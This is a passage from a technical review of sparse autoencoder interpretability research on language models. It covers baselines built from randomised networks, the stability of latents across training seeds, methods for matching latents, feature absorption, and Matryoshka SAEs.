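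In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, because the noise control had high entropy throughout and its latents were close to unexplainable. The trained model differed in having a group of latents with both high entropy and high scores. In randomised models, latents that responded to more tokens generally had worse explanations.

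Some published examples illustrate the difference. In a randomised Pythia-6.9B that kept its trained embeddings, latent 151030 at layer 28 fires on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Its automatic explanation misses this simple rule and describes common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts. In the trained model, latent 93790 at layer 8 fires on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. Latent 128309 at layer 12, also from the trained model, is less clear. It fires on fragments of "JDK6", on a file-path command and on an unreadable symbol.

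Single-token latents are unsurprising in a random transformer, because random updates are unlikely to cancel the token's vector in the residual stream, even by layer 28. An SAE latent for "lat" therefore describes that network correctly and isn't produced by the training method. The experiment shows that a high average score isn't enough to conclude that an SAE has found something the model learned, but it doesn't show that SAEs produce latents with no basis in the network.

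A researcher applying the test to a single latent would have to look for a counterpart in an SAE trained on the randomised model. The two networks use different directions, so the researcher has to compare latents by the tokens that activate them. The transformer's training isn't needed to explain a latent for "papers" if it appears in both SAEs. If the latent for economic development has no counterpart, it probably depends on learned computation, although a single SAE can also miss a latent by chance.

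The same design could test whole types of latent. Dorrell's account of opposite pairs requires only a signal that varies along a line and isn't at its minimum on most tokens. Random networks should have such signals too, so they should also produce dense opposite pairs. If they didn't, the pairs would depend more on learning than the account implies.

### Whether random networks preserve or create sparse structure

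Heap and colleagues examined two explanations for these results. Random weights may preserve the sparse structure of text, or they may amplify or create such structure.

Preservation is easy to show for a single matrix multiplication. Suppose an input is

x = Fz + noise

where the columns of F are feature directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WF)z + W·noise

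The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE can learn the columns of WF instead of those of F.

A real network also has nonlinear steps, so the researchers used a toy model to study their effect. They projected three sparse features into two dimensions, where the data points formed arms along the three feature directions. They then passed the points through a random two-layer MLP. The arms remained, and fewer points lay between them than before.

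A larger test compared data made from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, to Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs trained with a range of L1 penalties showed how sparse the latents could be for a given reconstruction quality. Before the inputs passed through a random MLP, SAEs could represent the sparse-feature data much more sparsely than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was small, which suggests that a random MLP makes even unstructured input look sparse. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method for representing words, also became easier to represent sparsely after a random MLP.

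These results support both explanations, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in random transformers. The measure is imperfect because sparse reconstruction also gets easier when the activations vary mainly in a few directions, even if no sparse features produced them. Preservation seems to matter more for the interpretability scores. A network could create sparse structure from noise, but an explanation that refers to the input words can succeed only if the latents still depend on those words.

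### One-layer models and board games

Earlier experiments had found a clearer gap between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer. This kept the distribution of weights but destroyed their arrangement. An SAE trained on the shuffled model found many single-token latents, such as ones for "span", "file" and "nature". Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them convincingly. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. According to Heap and colleagues, automatic scores also separated the trained and random versions of that model, which fits their results on small Pythia models.

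Bricken and colleagues also point to a test for individual latents. If a latent that activates on Arabic text also raises the probability of Arabic tokens, the distribution of the text alone can't explain the match, because it also depends on how later weights use the latent's direction, and those weights play no part in SAE training. There is no reason to expect such a match in a random network.

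The largest gap comes from board games. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on layer 6 of two eight-layer transformers that predict moves in chess and Othello. The input lists only the moves, so the model has to work out where the pieces are. For each possible fact about the board, such as a knight on f3, "coverage" takes the F1 of the latent that detects it best and averages over all the facts. "Reconstruction" tries to recover the board using only latents that detect some fact with a precision of at least 0.95. The best scores were:

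| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is the more informative measure here. A latent that fires on every token has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for a fact that is true on a fraction p of tokens. In Othello, a given square holds a disc of a given colour roughly a quarter of the time, so this useless latent would have an F1 of about 0.4, but it could not pass the precision threshold for reconstruction.

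Heap and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their results to the data. Concepts in language tend to be rare and to line up with particular words, while useful chess concepts can be common. The two studies also used different measures. A latent can score well on fuzzing if it has any describable pattern, including firing on a single token. On the board-game measures, a latent scores well only if it detects facts that the model must compute from many moves, which a single-token latent can't do reliably. Such tests can show that a particular latent depends on learned computation, but they need a list of known facts, which researchers rarely have for language.

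### Differences in decoder geometry

Randomising a network can also change the SAE in ways that don't depend on explanations. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, compare dictionaries using only their decoder columns. For latent i, they calculate the leverage

hᵢ = dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dᵢ

which is 1 if the other columns can't combine to produce dᵢ and lower if they can. The leverages of m latents in n dimensions always add up to n. The ratio

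R = n/(m(m − n)) · (Σ 1/hᵢ − m)

is 1 when all the leverages are equal and rises as they become more uneven. For example, three columns at 120 degrees to one another in a plane each have a leverage of 2/3, so R = 1. If two columns are identical and the third is perpendicular to them, the leverages are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and R is about 1.33.

Random dictionaries had R values between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All the published decoder matrices that Borobia and colleagues examined had higher values, from 1.0055 to 1.2018. They also compared SAEs trained with the same recipe on the language model SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialised copy. On the copy, R was only 1.0038 to 1.0065 at all ten layers tested. They conclude that the larger values reflect what the model learned.

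That is good evidence that training the model affects the dictionary as a whole, but not that any particular latent matches a feature, because trained activations may also vary more unevenly across directions, which alone could make the leverages uneven. R alone also can't identify a random network, since the highest value for the random copy exceeds the lowest value for a published dictionary.

### Random parts inside the SAE

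Another type of baseline uses a trained language model but randomises part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether an SAE must learn its directions to score well. In the paper's earlier experiments on synthetic data, SAEs reconstructed the data well but recovered the true features poorly. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, a TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

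On real activations, they trained three restricted SAEs alongside each ordinary one:

- A frozen decoder has random columns that never change. The encoder can still learn when each latent should fire.
- A soft-frozen decoder also starts with random columns, but each can move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- A frozen encoder has random rows that never change. The SAE can learn only the thresholds and what each latent writes.

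The following scores are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

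Probing measures how accurately the best single latent identifies a concept such as a profession or a language, and guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, RAVEL, researchers swap latent values to try to change one fact in the model without changing others. For example, a swap might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

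Korznikov and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini explain 200 latents per SAE and use each explanation to predict which texts activate the latent. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. They conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current metrics can't establish that features are meaningful.

The conclusion about metrics is sound, but "match" is too strong. The paper's main comparison takes the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline comes close to the full SAE on all of them. In probing, the frozen decoder keeps about 87% of the full SAE's advantage over guessing. In editing, an attempt that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail at the first task and succeed at the second. Relative to that score, the frozen decoder keeps only a quarter of the full SAE's advantage.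 On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 in editing, so the baselines' similar scores there are little evidence that they match trained SAEs.

Significance tests also favour full training. The researchers made 30 comparisons for each metric, covering two SAE designs, three model layers and five versions of the baselines. Full training was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the other comparisons may have missed real differences. The researchers did not test interpretability this way because those scores came from single runs.

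The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If r is a column's starting direction, the column can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where v is any direction perpendicular to r. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to r, so every latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with whichever feature reduces the loss most. The "starts with S" latent in the absorption study had a cosine of about 0.6 with its probe too. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has almost no chance of allowing exact alignment with a given feature, but a latent can be useful without it. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the possible cosine to about 0.31. It lowered the variance explained to 0.691 but the editing score only to 0.681, which supports their view that editing doesn't require close alignment.

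These baselines are better evidence about the scores than about any particular latent. Probing picks the best latent from tens of thousands, and some will correlate with a concept by chance, so a good result doesn't show that the SAE learned a latent for that concept. Interpretability scores are somewhat more informative. About 30% of latents with frozen encoder rows scored above 0.7. Even if every latent with a learned row did too, a score above 0.7 would multiply the odds that a latent's row is learned rather than random by only 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Such a score is even weaker evidence about the decoder direction, given how well the soft-frozen latents scored.

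## What recurs when only the random seed changes

Retraining an SAE with a new seed changes far less than randomising the network does. Most of the evidence comes from two studies that kept the order of the training data fixed, so their SAEs differ only because of their starting weights. Two such SAEs may still share anywhere from fewer than a third of their latents to most of them, depending partly on how researchers define a shared latent.

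### Matching latents between runs

The simplest matching rule compares each latent's decoder column with those of the other SAE and counts a match if the highest cosine similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.7. A stricter rule allows each latent only one partner and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose latents A1 and A2 in one SAE have these cosines with B1 and B2 in the other:

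| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both A1 and A2 have B1 as their nearest neighbour, so both count as matched. A one-to-one pairing that maximises total similarity instead matches A1 with B2 (0.6) and A2 with B1 (0.8), because their total of 1.4 exceeds the 1.0 from matching A1 with B1 (0.9) and A2 with B2 (0.1). A1's similarity to its partner is then below the threshold.

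Such conflicts are rare. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied both rules to the same SAEs, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also found little difference between the rules.

The choice of which weights to compare may matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues use only decoder columns. Paulo and Belrose compute one pairing from the decoder columns and another from the encoder rows. They call a latent shared only if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a similar strict measure and two looser ones, the average best cosine and the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7. The paper ignores the sign of the cosine, so on the looser measures a latent from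 a pair pointing in opposite directions could match the wrong member of that pair in another run.

Paulo and Belrose found that matched pairs fall into a high-cosine group and a low-cosine group, so a threshold between the two misclassifies few latents. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that raising it lowers the share of recurring latents in every SAE design they tried, without changing how the designs rank.

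### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. Two SAEs with different seeds shared 42% of their latents. On an MLP in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in all. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of returning in each new run, independently of the other runs, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have been missing from all eight. The 42% must therefore be an average over latents that differ greatly in how reliably they return, with some nearly always coming back and others almost never.

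Firing frequency accounts for part of this difference. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and those that fired least often had none. Between these extremes, however, many unmatched latents fired more often than latents that recurred in every run.

Latents that recurred in more runs had better automatic explanations on average, but some unmatched ones had good explanations too, so a single run can miss a pattern that another run captures clearly. One unmatched latent, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and a vague explanation about characters embedded in longer words.

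The overlap between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the total number of latents or the number active per token, and rose with longer training. In a 2025 preprint of the same paper, they attributed the differences between seeds to the loss having many local optima, and concluded that SAEs seem to differ more as they get larger.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They prove that if a model's representations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, an SAE with a nearly optimal loss and a suitable sparsity recovers the most common features first and adds rarer ones as it gets wider. In their tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, the widest of which had 131,072 latents.

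The most frequent latents recur reliably, which fits this theory. The 30% figure is harder to reconcile with it, because two nearly optimal SAEs of the same width should recover mostly the same features. Peng and colleagues could reply that training stops at a poor local optimum or that the sparsity was wrong, and the preprint's explanation supports the first reply. In that case, the theory would describe optimal SAEs more accurately than trained ones.

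### Why 30% and 75% are hard to compare

Gerasimov and colleagues report a much higher figure. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each on a billion tokens with 16,384 latents and k = 64. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This average can be compared directly with the share of latents that two runs have in common, so the number of seeds doesn't explain the gap.

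However, the studies differ in almost everything else. One trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the output of an MLP in Llama 3 8B and matched latents by both encoder and decoder. The other trained SAEs with an eighth as many latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 and matched them by decoder alone. Adding the encoder condition can only lower the figure, but neither study reports how much it would lower it on the other's SAEs.

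Pythia-160M allows a closer comparison. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of a version of this model. At layer 7, 57% of the latents returned in at least 95% of runs, so the average return rate was at least 54% (0.57 × 0.95). Paulo and Belrose found 42% at the same width. The results still differ even though the models are nearly the same and the SAEs are equally wide, so the gap may come from the matching rule, the place in the network or the training settings.

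Width doesn't have a consistent effect either. On layer 4 of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of latents that almost never recur fell from 22% to 9% as SAEs grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. On layer 7 of Pythia, the same change raised the share from 6% to 47%. Very small dictionaries seem stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that in SAEs with 15 latents, trained on sentences from a reasoning model, an average of 14 latents (93.3%) matched across five seeds.

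A recurrence rate therefore means little without its settings and matching rule, and neither 30% nor 75% can be read as the proportion of SAE latents that are "real".

### Latents that return and latents that do not

Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 runs to estimate a return rate for each latent. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In the main setting, about 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, so unfinished training can't fully explain why some latents are unstable.

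To measure how much stable and unstable latents contribute to the reconstruction, the researchers set some of each to zero. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable latents still reduced the explained variance only slightly, while removing the stable ones reduced it much more. GPT-2's predictions also worsened much more when the stable latents were removed and the resulting reconstruction replaced the original activation.

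However, the groups weren't matched for activation strength, and stable latents more often had very high activations. Part of the difference may reflect their larger contributions to the reconstruction.

Another experiment suggests that unstable latents are useful. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized new SAEs with the latents most likely to reappear across runs. After brief training on about 2 million tokens, these SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the originals. But during training, some latents moved towards directions that reappear less often, which would be unexpected if those directions were only noise.

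Unstable latents also tend to respond to different kinds of text than stable ones. Typical unstable latents responded to word beginnings such as "Tor" or "wr", while stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or to phrases such as "no longer". Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy.

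Individual unstable latents rarely recur across seeds, but together they span much the same space in each run. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable decoder columns explained another run's unstable columns nearly as well as they explained its own. This supports the idea that different runs represent the same region with different axes. In the synthetic test mentioned earlier, SAEs also recovered much of the plane that the unstable features shared.

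The real region spans far more dimensions than a plane, though. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate its effective dimension, which gives less weight to directions the columns barely use, at 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random vector would have around 60% of its squared length in a subspace with 60% of the dimensions, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. The synthetic plane took up only 2 of 32 dimensions, so it demonstrates the mechanism clearly but is a poor guide to how much instability the mechanism explains in GPT-2.

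### A shared direction is not a shared latent

Two latents can write the same direction and still fire on different tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove this with a signal that has strength a along a direction g. One latent takes the value a when a is at most 2 and 0 otherwise, while the other takes the value a when a is above 2 and 0 otherwise. The two latents have identical decoder columns and reconstruct the signal exactly, but they are never active at the same time. Conversely, if two perpendicular features always occur together with equal strength, their latents have identical activations but a decoder cosine of 0.

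The first example leaves out the encoder. A single ReLU latent that responds only to g could not switch off as the signal grows stronger. Absorption is a more realistic cause of the same mismatch, because a parent feature's latent can keep its decoder direction but not activate on certain words.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how often latents matched across seeds are interchangeable, using SAEs with an L1 penalty on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution, separately removed the contribution of its partner in an SAE from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first. Depending on the model, layer and width, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE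 had a random decoder or when Li shuffled the partners.

Li's formula for the same error at the layer where the SAE operates shows how loose a cosine of 0.7 is:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For a given c and ρ, the lowest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², reached when r = cρ. With c = 0.7 and perfectly matching activations, this is 0.51, about twice the limit. A pair needs cρ of at least 0.87 to stay within the limit. Two latents that only just meet the usual threshold for being the same therefore can't contribute nearly the same thing, even if they fire on exactly the same tokens.

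### How a transport plan represents an absorbed latent

One-to-one matching is also unsuited to absorption, since part of the parent's job moves to another latent. Suvorikova and colleagues allow a latent to have several partners. They give each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation, as a share of the SAE's total, and treat the comparison as a problem of moving weight from one SAE to the other. Moving a unit of weight from latent j to latent k costs

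2(1 − ρⱼₖ)

where ρⱼₖ is again the cosine between their activations. An optimal transport plan moves all the weight at the lowest total cost. In practice they add a term that spreads the weight slightly, which makes the plan unique and easier to compute.

The toy example from the absorption study shows what this does. The parent is present on 25% of tokens, the child on 5%, always with the parent, and each has strength 1. SAE A has a clean latent for each feature. SAE B has full absorption, so its parent latent fires on only 20% of tokens, and its child latent takes the value √2 on the remaining 5%. Before scaling to shares, the optimal plan is:

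| From SAE A | To B's parent latent | To B's child latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Child latent | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A fifth of the weight of A's parent latent goes to B's child latent, which is exactly the share that B absorbed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that these two shares are equal whenever the parent's strength is a fixed multiple of the child's on tokens where both occur.

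Matching latents by cosine would not distinguish an SAE with full absorption from an SAE with none. The parents' decoder columns are identical, and the children's have a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.707. The parents' encoder rows, f₀ and f₀ − f₁, also have a cosine of 1/√2, and the children's are both f₁. All four cosines exceed 0.7, so both latents would count as shared even under the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose.

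The transport result depends on a simplified setting with only these four latents. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same weight, so a split between two latents doesn't prove absorption. Comparing latents by their effects on the model's output can reverse the transport plan. In SAEs trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, almost 99% of the weight of one latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a similar latent from another seed, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. Ordinary feature splitting could produce the same pattern.

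In larger models, including GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, Suvorikova and colleagues grouped latents by weight. The weakest latents had about 10% of the total weight but accounted for 28% to 40% of the transport cost between seeds, while the strongest had about half the weight and accounted for 16% to 29%. Seeds therefore differ disproportionately in the latents that contribute little, much as Gerasimov and colleagues found with a different method.

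### Whether the same parents lose the same children

Absorption is known to recur, but no published study seems to have measured whether a new seed reproduces the same cases. For example, if the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short" in one run, nobody knows how often the corresponding latent will also fail to fire on "short" in a run with a different seed.

The evidence that absorption recurs across seeds comes from fewer seeds than the number of SAEs suggests. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in hundreds of SAEs, but nearly all were from Gemma Scope, where every SAE started from the same seed, according to Paulo and Belrose, who cite personal communication with Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Absorption is still very unlikely to be an accident of one seed, because these SAEs differ in layer, width and sparsity, and it also appeared in SAEs that other researchers trained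 on other models. But comparing the Gemma Scope SAEs can't show what a new seed would change. The shared seed also slightly weakens the argument based on the overlap of dense latents between Gemma Scope layers, although non-dense latents from the same SAEs showed almost no such overlap.

Paulo and Belrose think absorption does not cause most of the disagreement between seeds. Absorption becomes less common as k, the number of latents active per token, increases. If it were the main cause, raising k should have made their SAEs agree more, but they agreed less. They found no absorption in their own SAEs but caution that the available metric was designed mainly for the residual stream. Their argument is indirect and concerns the total amount of disagreement, so absorption could still vary a great deal between seeds while accounting for little of that total.

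Theory suggests that a common word should be absorbed more consistently across seeds than a rare one, if the SAE has a latent for it. Under an L1 penalty, the saving from absorbing a child is proportional to how often the child is present. Suvorikova and colleagues derive a formula in which the saving also grows with the strength of the parent relative to the child.

Whether an SAE has a specific latent that absorbs part of a more general one may depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues list a latent for words that start with L among their stable examples, while many latents for longer word beginnings are unstable. If that pattern holds widely, the same general latents could return in every run but fail to fire on different words. This is a conjecture that combines two separate findings, since the study didn't test any of these latents for absorption.

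Comparing the parent latent's decoder columns across runs cannot show whether the runs absorbed the same child feature, because absorption leaves the parent's column unchanged. Comparing its encoder rows is more informative. If one run absorbs child f₁ and another absorbs child f₂, the parent's encoder rows are f₀ − f₁ and f₀ − f₂, which have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If both runs absorb the same child, the cosine similarity is 1.

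A more direct test would repeat the spelling task on SAEs that differ only in seed and list the absorbed words for each letter. Suppose each run absorbs 20 of 200 words that start with S. Two runs would share about 2 absorbed words if their lists were unrelated, and all 20 if the set were fixed. Common words are more likely to have latents of their own in every run, so the overlap should be compared with that between random lists of equally common words. The test should also include several seeds, because the amount of absorption may vary too. Chanin found that on several other benchmark scores, each of three training seeds gave a different winner among four similar SAE designs.

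To find absorption in features other than spelling, researchers would need a method that doesn't rely on a list of words. *looking for feature absorption automatically*, a LessWrong post, proposed searching for latents that have similar effects on the model but never fire on the same token. The post reports that this doesn't work in practice. The criterion is also ambiguous, because two latents that divide one signal by its strength, as in the first example of Suvorikova and colleagues, would meet it too.

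### What greater stability under L1 shows

SAEs with an L1 penalty agree across seeds much more than TopK SAEs do. Paulo and Belrose found this on GPT-2 for both standard and Gated SAEs. The comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, also on GPT-2, includes reconstruction quality:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
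| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Poorer reconstruction can't explain all of the difference in stability. At a similar L0, the L1 SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately, and leaving out the difficult parts might make them more stable. But the second and third rows have almost the same reconstruction quality, and the L1 SAE is still far more stable. JumpReLU is also more stable than TopK when both have a reconstruction score of 0.902.

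L1 SAEs may agree across seeds because they find the network's features more reliably, or because the penalty pushes every run towards the same distortions. A single mechanism could do both. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 never occur together. The L1 penalty per token is 1 with a latent along each feature and √2 with latents at 45 degrees to them, so it favours the true features. If the two features instead always occur together, the penalty is 2 with separate latents and √2 with one latent along their sum, so it favours the mixture. Either result should recur under a new seed. A TopK SAE that can use two latents for these features can represent the second case equally well both ways, so the starting weights determine which it learns.

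Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R* that TopK, like L1, favours full absorption over separate latents. Partial absorption frees none of the k active slots under TopK, because both latents stay active, whereas under L1 even a little absorption lowers the penalty. L1 therefore pushes every parent and child latent towards absorption from the start of training, while TopK provides no such steady incentive. This could make absorption more repeatable across seeds under L1, though Jin and colleagues did not compare seeds.

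The available evidence on absorption also counts against treating stability across seeds as a sign that an SAE has recovered the model's features. L1 SAEs were the most stable design in the GPT-2 results, but they had the worst absorption scores among the widest SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues compared. Those SAEs were trained on Gemma 2 2B, so the two sets of results are only loosely comparable.

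Synthetic data could separate the two readings, because the true features are known. Researchers would train several seeds of each design on data with hierarchical features, then record how often each latent recurs and how closely it matches a true feature. If the extra latents that recur under L1 match true features, the penalty improves recovery. If most of them mix parent and child features, the penalty causes the same error in every run.

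## Removing absorption by changing the training objective

If the sparsity objective helps cause absorption, changing it should change how much absorption occurs, even with the same network and text. Researchers who redesign SAEs have run this experiment many times, usually to get more reliable latents. Their results support a causal role for the objective. It is harder to tell whether the new objectives recover the network's features more faithfully.

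### Nested groups of latents

An ordinary SAE reconstructs each activation once, using all of its latents. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a design that reconstructs it several times, with more latents each time. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. Their main version works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the latent values, and the BatchTopK rule selects the active ones.
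2. The latents have a fixed order, with cut-offs after the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.
3. For each cut-off, the decoder reconstructs the activation using only the latents before it.
4. Training minimises the sum of the five reconstruction errors, plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the input without the others, which favours common, general features. Later groups can add detail, but if a later latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs, the reconstructions that use only the earlier groups get worse.

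The toy model from the absorption study gives a sense of the size of this effect. The parent is present alone on 20% of tokens and with the child on 5%. Suppose the parent's latent forms an inner level by itself and the child's latent joins it only at the outer level. Under full absorption, the parent's latent is silent on the tokens with both features, so the inner level reconstructs nothing there and its average error rises by 0.05. If each level also has an L1 penalty, absorption saves 0.029λ at the outer level, as before, and 0.05λ at the inner level. Full absorption then beats no absorption only if

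0.05 < 0.079λ, or λ > 0.63

With a penalty that strong, a latent that should be 1 would shrink to below 0.7. Weaker penalties still allow a little partial absorption. At λ = 0.1, the best δ is about 0.1, compared with 1 in an ordinary SAE.

This protection works only when the parent and child latents are in different groups. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, every reconstruction includes both, and the training objective penalizes absorption no more than in an ordinary SAE.

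Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data, a tree of features in 20 dimensions. An ordinary SAE with the right number of latents showed absorption, with parent latents inactive whenever their children were active. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. However, the training details also list a controller that steered the Matryoshka SAE's L0 to the true value of about 1.23, so the result may not be due to nesting alone.

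The comparison on Gemma 2 2B is cleaner. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12, using 500 million tokens and the same data order and hyperparameters as the baselines. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The two designs had the same network, text, width and L0, so the tenfold difference in absorption must come from the nested loss or from chance differences between runs. Chance is unlikely, because Jin and colleagues later trained five seeds of each design at an L0 of 100 and found average absorption rates of 0.191 for BatchTopK and 0.036 for Matryoshka, with 95% confidence intervals far apart.

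Reconstruction is slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%, which leaves about 7% more error. At higher L0, replacing the activation inside Gemma with the reconstruction worsened the model's predictions about equally under both designs. Training took about 50% longer because of the extra reconstructions.

Individual SAE latents for a small, four-layer model trained on children's stories illustrate the lower rate. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names still fired on both.

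### The trade between absorption and hedging

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect narrow SAEs, which tend to merge correlated features, an error called hedging. *Feature Hedging* argues that the design therefore replaces absorption with hedging. Absorption gives the parent latent's encoder a negative component of the child feature, while hedging gives it a positive one, so the right balance between the two might cancel them out.

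To test this, they multiplied the loss of each inner level by a weight β. With β = 0 the SAE is an ordinary one, and with β = 1 it is a standard Matryoshka SAE. Their artificial data had one parent, present on 25% of inputs, and three children, each present on 15% of the parent's inputs. The inner level had a single latent. They started training from the correct solution and watched where it went:

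- With β = 0, the parent's encoder gained negative components of all three children, which is absorption.
- When only the inner loss could train the parent's latent, the equivalent of an infinite β, the encoder gained positive components instead, which is hedging.
- With β = 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled and the SAE stayed close to the correct features.

No single weight works for every child, though. When the three children were present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best compromise was a β of about 0.17, and the parent's latent still absorbed the rarest child slightly and hedged towards the most common one. In the toy calculations, the saving from absorption and its cost at the inner level are both proportional to how often the child is present, so the best δ doesn't depend on that frequency. Hedging does, which may explain why one weight can't suit all the children.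 In the earlier single-latent example, the merged direction contained 0.24 of a child present on 20% of the parent's tokens, but 0.85 of a child present on 75%.

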